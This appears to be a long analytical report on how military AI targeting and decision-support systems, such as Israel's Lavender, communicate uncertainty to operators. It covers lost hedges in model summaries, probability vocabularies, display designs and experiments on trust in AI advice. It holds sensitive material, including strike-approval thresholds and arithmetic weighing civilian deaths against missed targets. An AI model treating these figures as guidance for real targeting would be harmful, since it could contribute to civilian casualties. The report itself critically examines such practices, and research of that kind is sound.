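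Vetting a recommendation from Lavender or Gospel took anywhere from three minutes to five hours, according to *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation reprinted in the NZ Herald. Before the war, a Lavender prediction needed two supporting pieces of intelligence from human sources. Commanders cut this to one when the war began, and a soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked with none.

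Based on this reporting, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) concludes that the early accounts of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong. It also concludes that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. This conclusion about confidence levels is well supported, since commanders chose how much corroboration to require. But rejecting the early accounts goes further than the evidence. Some reviews may have taken hours and others seconds, particularly since procedures reportedly differed between sectors and commanders (RUSI, *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*).

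If Kahn and colleagues are right, better operator training alone could not have solved the problem. An officer who followed the rules exactly would still have approved targets at the error rate his superiors had accepted. One of the +972 sources similarly said that the army treated mistakes "statistically".

#### Cut-offs for civilian harm

Israel also used numerical limits for expected civilian deaths. *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026) discusses the documentary *NAZA*, in which 24 anonymous military insiders describe the bombing of Gaza. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* criticises the film for omitting verification and context. But the military acknowledges using the limits, and says that they determined how senior the approving officer had to be and that the officer still had to judge whether the expected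 harm was excessive.

Comparing a single estimate of civilian deaths with a fixed limit can hide a wide margin of error. An order on 7 October 2023 reportedly let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked up to 20 civilian lives. If the estimate for a strike is 18 deaths but the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 35, an officer who sees only the 18 can approve the strike. Including the range would alert the officer that a more senior person might need to decide.

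Dwoskin describes an even cruder estimate for about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Software counted the phones connecting to a nearby tower, divided that count by the number of people thought to live in the district, and showed a green light if the estimated occupancy was 25% or less. A green light was enough to send the building to a commander for a decision. Suppose 10,000 people normally live in a district and the tower detects 2,400 phones, which gives 24% and a green light. If only 60% of the people present have a working phone, 4,000 people are there and the true occupancy is 40%. Even if 24% were correct, about 12 people would remain in a typical building with 50 residents.

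### Lost hedges and circular reports

Analysts also express uncertainty in words. Under the American intelligence community's analytic standards, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%, and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. If a language model shortens "a single source reports that the battalion has likely crossed the river" to "the battalion has crossed the river", it removes both the probability and the warning that the report has only one source. The new sentence reads better, so an editor may not notice the loss.

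Research on summaries of scientific papers gives some idea of how often this happens. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Three of the models stated findings more broadly than the originals in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of an overbroad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries by people. These rates may not hold for current models or for intelligence reports, because the models tested date from early 2025 or before, and stating a finding too broadly is a slightly different error from leaving out a "likely".

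In *LLM Forensic Evaluation* (Nias, Aryal and colleagues, 2026), people rated 240 model responses on a five-point scale, including answers about whether to engage an enemy ship or retreat from it. Average ratings for qualities such as plausibility and usefulness for action were between 3.4 and 4.2, but the averages were 2.2 for uncertainty and 2.4 for making sources and assumptions clear. Agreement between raters about uncertainty was barely above chance, at 0.04 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that readers may take different levels of doubt from the same text. The study did not start from hedged reports, so it does not show how often hedges are lost.

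Repeated summarising makes the loss worse. If four headquarters summarise a report in turn, and each keeps a given hedge 90% of the time, the hedge survives all four summaries about 66% of the time. Human staff drop hedges too, but a model can process every report in the same way, so a tendency to drop them would affect all the reporting.

A model's summary can also be mistaken for new evidence, which intelligence officers call circular reporting. Suppose a division's model reads an intercepted call and writes that a launcher is probably at the crossroads. The division files this summary in a shared database. The corps' model later finds both the call and the summary, and reports that two sources place a launcher there. This is the same double counting that raised 69% to 95%, but it is harder to detect because the summary's wording, date and author differ from the call's.

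Uncertainty could be lost in the Israeli reports described by Dwoskin. An individual analyst could click through to the information behind a prediction, but senior commanders did not learn whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. A former senior official doubted that even the people preparing the reports always knew.

### Remedies along the chain

#### Carrying probabilities forward

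Each step can pass on probabilities and leave the cut-off to whoever makes the decision. If a unit needs a common cut-off, the list can show its value, who set it and when, and the measured error rate for items scoring just above it.

Uncertainty can be lost when a message format has no field for it. Cursor on Target, a format that American forces use to share positions, has fields for position error and for whether a person or a machine supplied the position. Its core fields do not include the probability that an object's label is right, so developers have to add an extension for it. The probability is then lost at any receiving system that doesn't read the extension.

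Bandwidth also limits how much of the model's uncertainty can be sent. Tomsett and colleagues expect coalition networks to be slow and unreliable. Suppose a network carries 1,000 tracks and updates each one every ten seconds. If a label and a score take one byte each, sending only the most likely label and its score for each track takes 1.6 kilobits a second. Sending scores for all 40 categories takes 32 kilobits a second, which is too much for a 16-kilobit radio link. Sending the three most likely labels with their scores takes only 4.8 kilobits a second, and keeps alternatives such as "crane lorry, 25%" that would prompt a second look.

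A single probability also conceals how much evidence supports it. Tomsett and colleagues recommend subjective logic, which carries ignorance as a separate quantity. In its standard form, r observations for a claim and s against it give

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

A detector that was right in nine of ten trials has a belief of 0.75 and an uncertainty of 0.17, while one that was right in 900 of 1,000 has a belief of 0.90 and an uncertainty of 0.002. Both were right 90% of the time, but the commander has far more reason to rely on the second. Fusion software needs a method for combining these numbers, and it still has to remove duplicates first.

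#### Keeping links to sources

An identifier for each original observation lets software find duplicates and readers trace a claim back to its source. A common type of identifier takes 16 bytes. Attaching four to every update in the example would add about 51 kilobits a second, but a system can reduce this by sending them only when the sources change.

Opening the source is harder. A five-megabyte image takes about 42 minutes to cross a 16-kilobit-per-second link, so a forward unit may need a small cropped copy. Some readers will also lack clearance for an intercept or an informant's report. Software can give such sources coded identifiers, which show that two reports share a source without identifying it. This works only if partners use the same code for the same observation, and some intelligence services may refuse because even a coded list could reveal how often they collect intelligence.

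#### Marking machine-written text

A label on machine-written text should list the model version and the sources it used. Fusion software can then count only the underlying observations instead of treating the text as new evidence. With only an "AI-generated" label, the software could not do this, and readers would learn little from the label once most summaries carried it.

A mark showing that text came from a model is easily lost. An officer who copies a sentence into a slide usually leaves behind the data attached to the document, so the briefing software has to preserve marks for individual passages. If an officer changes half the words in a summary, it may count as human work even though every fact in it came from the model. Source links therefore have to stay with the claims after someone rewrites them, and an officer who adds new information has to add its source.

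## Ways of showing uncertainty on the operator's screen

An operator can misread a probability even when the screen displays it correctly, and people misread each display format in a different way. For example, if a detector gives a vehicle a 69% chance of being a missile launcher, the screen could show the word "likely", the figure 69%, a count of similar cases, a list of possible labels or a coloured symbol.

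### Words and percentages

Words such as "likely" are quick to read and easy to say over a radio, but people attach different probabilities to them. Intelligence services therefore publish tables that fix their meanings. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American intelligence agencies, published its table in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). The British table, the Probability Yardstick, gives approximate figures and appears in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

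| American terms | Range | British term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
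| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

Coalition partners can't treat the words in the two tables as interchangeable, even though the tables look alike. A 42% chance of an attack is "unlikely" in an American report and a "realistic possibility" in a British one, which sounds much more like a warning. The British scale also has gaps between its bands. The gaps suit analysts, who can rarely tell 76% from 79%, but software produces exact numbers, so a developer would have to decide whether 92% counts as "highly likely" or "almost certain".

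The range of probabilities that a phrase covers can be too wide for the decision at hand. The American band for "almost certain" runs from 95% to 99%. If a wrong strike does 50 times as much harm as a missed target, striking does less harm than holding fire only when the probability that the target is valid is above about 98%. Counting a missed target as one unit of harm, 100 strikes at 95% would do 250 units, compared with 95 for holding fire. At 99%, they would do 50, compared with 99. An operator who sees only the words "almost certain" cannot tell which option would do less harm.

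The UK government prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgements have no quantitative data behind them, and a number could make them look too precise. A detector tested on thousands of vehicles does have such data, so a percentage is justified, and the operator can compare it with a threshold. But 92% looks just as exact when no test supports it, and 92.3% looks even more exact. Showing the word and the number together, as in "very likely (92%)", at least means the reader doesn't have to remember the table that defines the words.

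Software that reads analysts' reports has to interpret words such as "likely", which ICD 203 defines as a 55–80% chance. A contributor to The Cipher Brief who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls that only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 framework. That is one person's experience, but it is a reason not to let software convert every "likely" in an old report into 55–80%.

### How likely a claim is and how good the evidence is

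ICD 203 separates two kinds of uncertainty. Likelihood is the chance that an event will happen. Confidence is the analyst's trust in the basis for a judgement, which includes the amount and quality of the source material, the logic and the analyst's understanding of the topic. To avoid confusion, analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

AI developers use "confidence" to mean likelihood. An intelligence officer who reads "launcher, confidence 92%" could reasonably take it to mean that the evidence is good, when the number is only the detector's estimate of how likely the label is to be correct.

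The British system rates the evidence separately as high, moderate or low. Analysts base this rating on the information available, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and changeable the situation is. A short statement then gives the source of the remaining uncertainty and, where appropriate, a way to reduce it.

A single AI score combines uncertainty that another image could reduce with uncertainty that it could not, so the operator cannot tell from the score which objects are worth another look. Suppose a detector shows a 70% probability that each of two vehicles is a missile launcher. The first is in plain view, but its type looks the same from above with or without missiles, and 70% of such vehicles in tests were launchers. The second is half hidden by trees. Another picture from the same angle would add little about the first vehicle, while a clear picture of the second could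 move its probability to 5% or 98%.

Separating them takes only a few more words. Here is an invented alert for the vehicle at the crossroads, before and after:

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Launcher at crossroads. Confidence 69%. |
| Rewritten: likelihood | The vehicle is likely a missile launcher (69%). It could be a crane lorry (25%). |
| Rewritten: evidence | Confidence in this estimate is low. It relies on one radar image from 40 minutes ago. |
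| Rewritten: next step | A drone pass could tell a launcher from a crane lorry. |

If fusion software counted the same image twice and raised the likelihood to 95%, the evidence line would still show a single image, and an alert operator could catch the mistake.

The two ratings are not fully independent. The National Intelligence University (2024), in a 2019 paper that ODNI later released, gives an example of a nonsensical pairing in which analysts have low confidence in their estimate that one country will "almost certainly" invade another tomorrow. The quarry nomination described earlier has the same fault of claiming near certainty on weak evidence, since its detector reported 92% for a vehicle in a shed and nobody had tested the detector on sheds. Adding "low confidence" to the 92% would not fix this. The alert should leave out the number and read "possible launcher; accuracy in sheds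 not measured".

American intelligence agencies have struggled for years to distinguish confidence from likelihood. According to the National Intelligence University, they disagreed about the criteria for each confidence level, most products seemed to default to "moderate", and senior readers were confused. The ban on mixing confidence and likelihood in one sentence did not end the confusion. Describing a specific weakness in the evidence, such as "one image, 40 minutes old", is therefore probably more useful to an operator than the word "low".

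Neither country designed its scale for AI output. Two British intelligence bodies commissioned *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) from CETaS, the Alan Turing Institute's security research centre. The study recommended official guidance on communicating uncertainty in intelligence that uses AI, but the government's 2025 explanation of the yardstick does not mention AI. CETaS also found that decision-makers were more willing to trust an AI-derived insight when non-AI sources supported it, so the evidence line could usefully show whether any do.

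### Frequencies, ranges and ranked alternatives

A frequency expresses the probability as a count, such as "of 1,000 vehicles that looked like this in tests, 690 were launchers". The reader can see that the figure describes a group of cases and where it came from. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) cites a skin cancer screening experiment in which a frequency format helped people judge when to rely on the model and weakened confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

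A rounded frequency such as "9 of 10 like this were right" can mislead because it doesn't show how many cases testers checked. If they checked only ten, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%. If they checked 1,000 and 900 were right, the plausible range is about 88% to 92%. The phrase "like this" also doesn't specify the comparison group. The detector discussed earlier was right for 900 of 1,000 detections overall but for only 410 of 500 over forest, and an operator looking at a forest needs the forest count.

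Ranges suit quantities. If a forecast puts a brigade's fuel needs between 12,000 and 20,000 litres, a planner can judge how much to hold in reserve, which is not possible from a single figure of 16,000 litres. But readers may treat the ends of the range as firm limits, even though one outcome in 20 should fall outside a 95% range. They may also think that every value inside the range is equally likely.

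When a chart shows a forecast's range as a shaded band, people may not be able to tell from it which forecasts are more uncertain. Rollwagen and colleagues tested a scheduling system with 16 staff at one hospital, 12 of whom were ward managers or their assistants. The system forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent. Participants saw the forecast as a plain line and as a line inside a 95% band. They identified the days that required action about equally well with both, averaging 0.96 and 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. When the researchers asked which days had the most or least uncertain forecasts, the scores with the band were only 0.31 and 0.38.

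Even after reading an explanatory note, participants often chose the day on which the band reached its highest or lowest point, when they should have judged by the band's width. A supply officer reading a fuel-demand chart could easily make the same mistake and prepare for the day with the highest forecast demand instead of the least predictable day. Rollwagen and colleagues recommend written warnings, worked examples and a suggested action. For the fuel forecast, the screen could show "Thursday is hard to predict. Hold 4,000 litres in reserve."

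A ranked list of alternatives shows what else the object might be. An operator who sees "Launcher 69%, crane lorry 25%, other 6%" knows what to look for in a second image. The most common misreading is to treat the first entry as the answer. Leaving out the percentages makes this worse, because "launcher, crane lorry" looks the same whether the split is 69 to 25 or 48 to 47. The list also needs an "other" entry, since the true object may be something the model has no label for.

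### Map symbols and the TAK display study

Many operators work from a map, which has little room for text. The latest version of NATO's symbol standard, APP-6E, has a mark for uncertain position. Luciad's software guide *Area of uncertainty* describes the mark as a circle or an ellipse around the area where the object is most likely to be, based on its last reported position and the sensor's accuracy.

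A circle around a vehicle's estimated position is easy to understand, but it needs a label giving the probability that the vehicle is inside. If position errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 metres in each direction, a circle with a 50% chance of containing the vehicle has a radius of 24 metres, and one with a 95% chance has a radius of 49 metres. A user who doesn't know which one the software has drawn may search too small an area. The circle also applies only to the time of the report. A lorry driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be ten kilometres away after 15 minutes, so the software should enlarge the circle with time or show the report's age. The size of the circle also doesn't indicate whether the software has identified the vehicle correctly.

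*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (2025) tested ways to show doubt about a possible target's label on the Tactical Awareness Kit (TAK), a map application that shows soldiers where friendly and enemy forces are. Aided target recognition software, which finds and labels possible targets, supplied the labels, each with a probability. The researchers built a battle scenario in an Army simulator, fed it to the TAK map and paused it at decision points to test how well users understood the situation.

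One design showed the probabilities in a label that was always visible. The other showed a dot that users had to hover over to read the details. Situational awareness was highest with the label, and the researchers point out that the label ensured users read all the relevant probabilities.

The study had few users and compared only two designs, so its result justifies a larger trial but little more. The result fits common sense, because an operator who sees no sign of doubt has no reason to look for it. But the advantage of permanent labels might disappear on a crowded map, where 200 of them would cover the symbols beneath. A designer could keep labels only for objects near a decision threshold or under consideration for attack.

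### Explanations

An explanation shows the operator why the system gave its answer, for example by highlighting the part of the image that most affected the label. In principle, this lets the operator spot a bad reason. If the road is highlighted instead of the vehicle, the detector has probably learned the wrong thing.

Explanations may mainly make people more comfortable. In a study partly funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025, *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*) gave simulated medical triage cases to 263 civilians with no medical training. Some participants saw explanations of the AI's decisions by default, some had to press a button to see them, and some had none. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when the AI had made the same choice as the participant. Trust was lower without explanations,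 but that difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.10). Explanations had the most effect on people who already agreed with the AI.

This pattern is worrying for targeting because an operator who shares the detector's mistake would get extra reassurance, while one who has spotted it would be little affected. However, the experiment measured trust rather than decision quality, and its participants were novices.

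The hospital study also tested explanations for six suggested changes to a shift plan. Participants accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with explanations and 4.44 without. Eye tracking showed that the explanations drew attention away from the shift plan and towards the advice. The plan's median share of viewing time was 71% without explanations and 64% with them. Rollwagen and colleagues conclude that people used the explanations as reassurance instead of checking for themselves. A caption such as "flagged for launch rails" might likewise keep an analyst from studying the picture.

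The form of explanation matters too. *Achieving Rapid Trust of Adaptable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, from the US-UK defence research alliance DAIS, reports that users preferred explanation by example for images, audio and sensor data. For text, they preferred a method that shows which words most influenced the label. People can prefer an explanation that does not help them, but examples that include mistakes show an operator what an error looks like. For instance, one of three similar test images might show a crane lorry that the detector called a launcher.

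### Deliberate friction

Friction is anything that deliberately slows approval. The system can make operators enter their own judgement before seeing its answer, require a written reason, or impose a short wait. Friction is meant for people like the artillery targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept".

Evidence from civilian tasks suggests that people are less prone to automation bias when the screen doesn't show an AI's suggestion straight away. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some had to decide before seeing the suggestion, wait for it or ask for it. They followed wrong suggestions less often than people who immediately received suggestions with explanations. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a military that chose its software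 by user satisfaction might reject the better design.

Asking people for a judgement before showing them the AI's output can also make them less likely to accept correct advice. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays. Those who recorded their own findings first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. The extra step did not lengthen the task, perhaps because they would have had to study the image anyway.

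Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose operators would approve all of 100 nominations, 90 of them correct, and that with friction they catch four of the ten errors but also reject five valid targets. If a missed target does one unit of harm and a wrong strike does 50, friction reduces the total from 500 units to 305. For an air defence crew, if a wrong strike does one unit of harm and a missed target does 50, friction raises the total from 10 units to 256.

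Requiring a three-minute written reason for every target would take 17 hours of staff time a day at the average rate of the 2026 campaign against Iran, about 340 targets a day. Operators under pressure would soon paste in the same sentence each time. A unit would do better to require reasons only where they could change the outcome, such as when the case falls outside the tested conditions or the last human check is years old. The reason should also answer a specific question, such as "What shows that this building is still in military use?", which is harder to answer with a stock phrase than "Reason for approval".

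### Overload and lower confidence

A common objection is that uncertainty displays will overload operators, who already have too much to look at. The hospital staff seemed to share this concern. Of 44 remarks about the uncertainty display and its explanation, 23 were negative and five positive. One participant complained of "far too much information", and another asked what to do with the uncertainty.

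But the extra information did little harm to the main task, since participants still found the days that needed action. Their overall ratings of the system did not differ significantly between versions either. The complaints were about a band that people could not read and that led to no action, which is a reason to choose a better form. Leaving uncertainty out also has drawbacks. Rollwagen and colleagues cite a study of 17 lay people in which seeing uncertainty prompted more careful reasoning and less over-reliance on the model.

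Designers often respond to overload by hiding details until the user asks for them, as the hospital researchers suggest, but the TAK result suggests that hiding too much is risky. A reasonable compromise is to keep in view anything that could change the decision, such as a likely alternative or an old image, and to put the rest behind a click.

More seriously, showing uncertainty in the hospital study lowered people's confidence in their decisions. On a seven-point scale, average confidence was 5.00 with the plain line and 3.94 with the band. With an added comparison of last month's forecasts and actual results, it was 4.44, which was not reliably different from either.

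A drop in confidence is an improvement if people are surer than their accuracy warrants. In this study, confidence had no significant relationship with performance, so the higher figure was not evidence of better decisions. The study also can't show that 3.94 was the right level of confidence, because the researchers drew the bands by hand to suit the tasks.

The reason for the drop in confidence matters more than its size. A useful display would make operators less sure about doubtful outputs and leave them sure about sound ones. The nurses misread the band, so they may have doubted every day's forecast equally because the chart confused them. Such doubt takes up time without helping anyone find the weak forecasts. In a military trial, testers could check for this by recording operators' confidence separately for correct and wrong outputs.

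An operator who loses confidence in his own judgement may also defer to the software, which would defeat the purpose of the display. In the part of the study about suggested shift changes, participants who felt more confident accepted fewer suggestions, though this is only a correlation among 16 people.

### Designs for seconds and for hours

An air defence crew with 30 seconds to decide cannot read an evidence statement. It needs one visible mark per track, based on a cut-off that a commander has approved in advance. Probability words could mislead the crew. If missing a missile is 50 times as harmful as firing at a false track, the crew should fire at any track with more than about a 2% chance of being a missile, yet a 10% chance is "very unlikely" under ICD 203. "Above firing threshold" would be a better label. The only alternative explanation that the screen must still show is a civilian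 aircraft, because that possibility changes the harm a mistake would do, and therefore the threshold.

Soldiers on foot may face similar time limits. In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano consider future headsets that would show a yes-or-no threat assessment and an estimate of the algorithm's uncertainty. Soldiers would have to rely on practice rather than explanation to interpret such a display. In training, they can learn what each mark has meant in past trials, including when it was wrong.

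A strike cell with ten minutes can use the rewritten alert, which gives the likelihood, main alternative, evidence and next step. It also has time to ask an analyst for their own label before showing them the detector's, and to send a drone. If the system has abstained, the alert should show that in place of the percentage.

Staff planning tomorrow's strikes have hours, so speed is a poor reason to show them only a score. They have time to read frequencies for the relevant terrain, open the source images and write down why a building is still a military target. They can also revisit the decision. If they approve a fixed target at noon for a strike at midnight, new evidence may arrive in between, so the screen should show what has changed since the approval and prompt them to decide again if any of it contradicts the original reason.

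## How soldiers and cadets respond to stated confidence

Three experiments have tested how military personnel respond to advice labelled as coming from AI. American cadets identified aircraft, Israeli personnel considered strikes, and Australian trainee officers watched film of possible attackers. None found the widespread deference to software that critics of military AI often expect. Accounts of real operations describe more deference, and the difference is partly due to how the experiments were designed.

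### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues surveyed cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Of 529 students invited from a compulsory course, 236 took part for a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university. This comparison group came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn conducted for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

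Participants used an aircraft's wing taper, wing tips and tail to decide whether it was friendly or enemy. They completed five untimed practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. In the five easier test rounds, they could see enough to work out the answer.

Participants first gave an answer, then usually received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The recommendation came with a statement that the adviser either had undergone extensive testing and training for these conditions or was still undergoing both. Participants could then keep or change their answer. The researchers randomised the type of adviser, the statement about testing and whether the advice was right.

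In this experiment, "confidence" meant the statement about testing. Participants saw no score such as 92%, so the results show how people respond to brief context rather than to a probability.

| Result | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answer, well-tested adviser | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer, adviser still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, easier rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
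| Rejected right AI advice, easier rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, but this description made almost no difference to the civilians. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to either group. People in the full survey of 9,000 did respond to the description of testing, so the civilian result may not hold beyond this young, educated group.

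In the paper's text, the overall rate at which people changed their answers is 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for civilians, but in its tables the rates are 14% and 23%. Civilians changed their answers more often in both, so the direction of the difference is more trustworthy than its size.

The percentages for wrong and right advice seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, about half of which had wrong advice. The paper's statistical model, which covers only rounds with wrong advice, estimates that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%. The cadets still did better, but the risk of following each piece of wrong advice was about twice the figure in the table.

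The 45% figure for rejecting correct advice is probably misleading. Cadets had 516 of these rounds, so the advice would have been correct in about 258. The paper counts 229 rejections, which would be 89% of those rounds. Cadets had identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, so in many of the 229 cases they had probably already given the right answer and kept it. The paper describes a filter for advice that contradicted the first answer, but the totals are too large for that filter to have been applied. The figure therefore doesn't show that people reject correct advice nearly half the time, or that the two groups are equally averse to it.

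### When it makes sense to follow advice

Suppose a person is right with probability a, an adviser is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. If they disagree about whether an aircraft is friendly or enemy, exactly one of them is right. The chance that it is the adviser is

q(1 − a) / [q(1 − a) + a(1 − q)].

When the two disagree, the adviser is more likely than not to be right only if the adviser's accuracy (q) is higher than the person's (a), so the person should switch only in that case. A cadet who is right 77% of the time should follow an adviser who is right 90% of the time, because the adviser will be right in 73% of their disagreements. If the adviser is right only half the time, that falls to 23%.

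In the experiment, the AI was right about half the time whether or not the text described it as well tested. The cadets reasonably trusted it more when they read that it was well tested, but this extra trust could not have improved their answers on average. A statement about testing is useful only when it reflects a difference in accuracy, and the phrase "extensive testing" leaves out what the tests found.

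The civilians averaged 52% in the practice rounds, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow almost any adviser, so part of the difference between the groups may reflect skill at the task. The difference remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

The three years between the surveys also matter, because many people first used a chatbot in that period. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is true of respondents' first answers, but less clearly true of their decisions to trust an algorithm.

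### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky, is closer to military practice. The researchers built a replica of a decision support system used in targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reproduces in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the recommendation reduced this aversion.

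Shereshevsky writes in his summary that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, and that more detailed information eliminated this gap. He found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations. Neither the abstract nor his summary gives effect sizes, so readers cannot tell whether the gap was closer to two percentage points or 20, a difference that would matter to a commander.

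People can be more cautious about software when many civilians are at risk even if they trust it as much as they do in other cases. Suppose an officer thinks human analysts are right 95% of the time and the software 92%. If a wrong strike does five times as much harm as a missed target, the threshold for striking is 83%, and the officer approves a strike recommended by either. If it does 15 times as much harm, the threshold is about 94%, and the officer approves only a strike recommended by the analysts, although the officer's trust in the software hasn't changed.

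Officers can approve more strikes and still make worse decisions. Suppose added detail leads them to approve 15 more strikes, of which 12 are on valid targets and three are mistakes. If a wrong strike does ten times as much harm as a missed target, the extra approvals prevent 12 units of harm and cause 30. They would do more good than harm only if more than ten in 11 were right. An experiment can test whether detail improves judgment only if it uses recommendations known to be right or wrong. Useful detail should raise approval of the right ones and lower approval of the wrong ones.

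According to the abstract, explanations promoted more thoughtful evaluation. This is plausible because people who can see the evidence have less need to rely on its source. But in the civilian display studies, explanations could also reassure people without improving their choices, and either effect could produce a smaller gap between human and AI sources.

Comparing officers' responses to human and AI sources also cannot rule out rubber-stamping. Officers who approved 95% of human recommendations and 90% of the software's would count as averse to software, even if they barely checked either. Preferring the human source would be an error only if the human analysts were no more accurate.

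### The Australian simulation

In the Australian experiment, participants could see the possible attacker for themselves. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers 12 film clips each in August and September 2024 (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). The trainees acted as the gunner of a remote weapon 500 metres away, protecting colleagues on reconnaissance. They could shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

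Each clip lasted about 20 seconds. In some, an unknown person came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera, and in others a person walked past with a gun or a phone. Some clips had boxes and labels imitating a vision model's output, and some of those labels were wrong. The researchers recorded whether participants fired and compared that with what the rules of engagement required.

The labels had no statistically significant effect, whether right or wrong. Participants seem to have relied on their own judgment of the footage, which was often wrong. If the published model is a standard logistic one, its coefficients for the clearer cabin footage imply that participants decided correctly about 93% of the time when the person had a rifle, but only 29% of the time when the person had a camera. Heeding an accurate "camera" label could have prevented many wrongful shots.

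The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect. For correct labels in the clearer cabin clips, the estimated effect was zero, but the margin of error allows the odds of a correct decision to be anywhere from about a third lower to 50% higher. The researchers had told participants that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them. Dobos and colleagues also suggest that people prefer what they perceive directly to information from an unfamiliar tool. Most users of a system such as Maven see the software's map and selected images rather than the scene itself.

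### How an AI's confidence changes a person's own

An operator who rejects an AI's label may still be influenced by its stated confidence. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 270 American adults to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered 40 questions alone, then 40 alongside an AI, then another 40 alone, and gave their confidence in each answer. The AI was right 80% of the time and its average confidence was 80.4%, so it was well calibrated overall.

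When people worked with the AI, the gap between their average confidence and the AI's narrowed by 0.42 standard deviations. When they worked alone afterwards, the gap was still 0.30 standard deviations smaller than at the start. Their accuracy averaged 64% and did not change significantly. Someone with that accuracy who adopts the AI's confidence of 80% becomes overconfident by 16 percentage points, even though the AI's confidence is justified.

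Immediate feedback on right and wrong answers, which strike staff rarely get, weakened the effect. Among people who got feedback, the change that remained in the last stage was small enough to be due to chance.

This borrowed confidence can make two opinions look more independent than they are. Suppose a vehicle is equally likely to be a launcher or a lorry, and a detector with 80% accuracy calls it a launcher. An analyst agrees and is "80% sure". Treating the two opinions as independent evidence gives a 94% probability that it is a launcher. If the analyst's own judgement is right only 64% of the time, the correct probability is 88%, and if the analyst has copied the detector, it is 80%.

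Asking people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's answer would not fully prevent this. Participants in Li and colleagues' study always gave their own answer and confidence first, and their general level of confidence still moved towards the AI's over many questions.

A more cautious AI can have the opposite effect. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed cancer. They practised with an AI that was 94% accurate, then worked without it. During practice, one group saw cautious probabilities that understated the AI's accuracy, another saw well-calibrated probabilities, which were therefore mostly extreme, and the rest saw only the AI's labels.

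Calibration improved only in the group that saw the cautious probabilities. When people in this group gave a probability of 90%, the true rate was about 68% before they practised with the AI and about 77% afterwards. Accuracy rose by around three percentage points in all the groups, so people who saw the cautious display mainly learned to make less extreme claims.

This supports using cautious scores in some training exercises, because the novices needed to learn the limits of their own judgement. It does not support using them in operations, where a crew needs to know how often the system is right. An air defence crew that sees a score of 60% for tracks that are missiles 90% of the time may hold fire when it should shoot.

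### The Patriot shootdowns and the *Vincennes*

In two older air defence cases, operators erred in opposite directions. Neither system used modern machine learning, but crews had to decide quickly how much to rely on software that classified aircraft.

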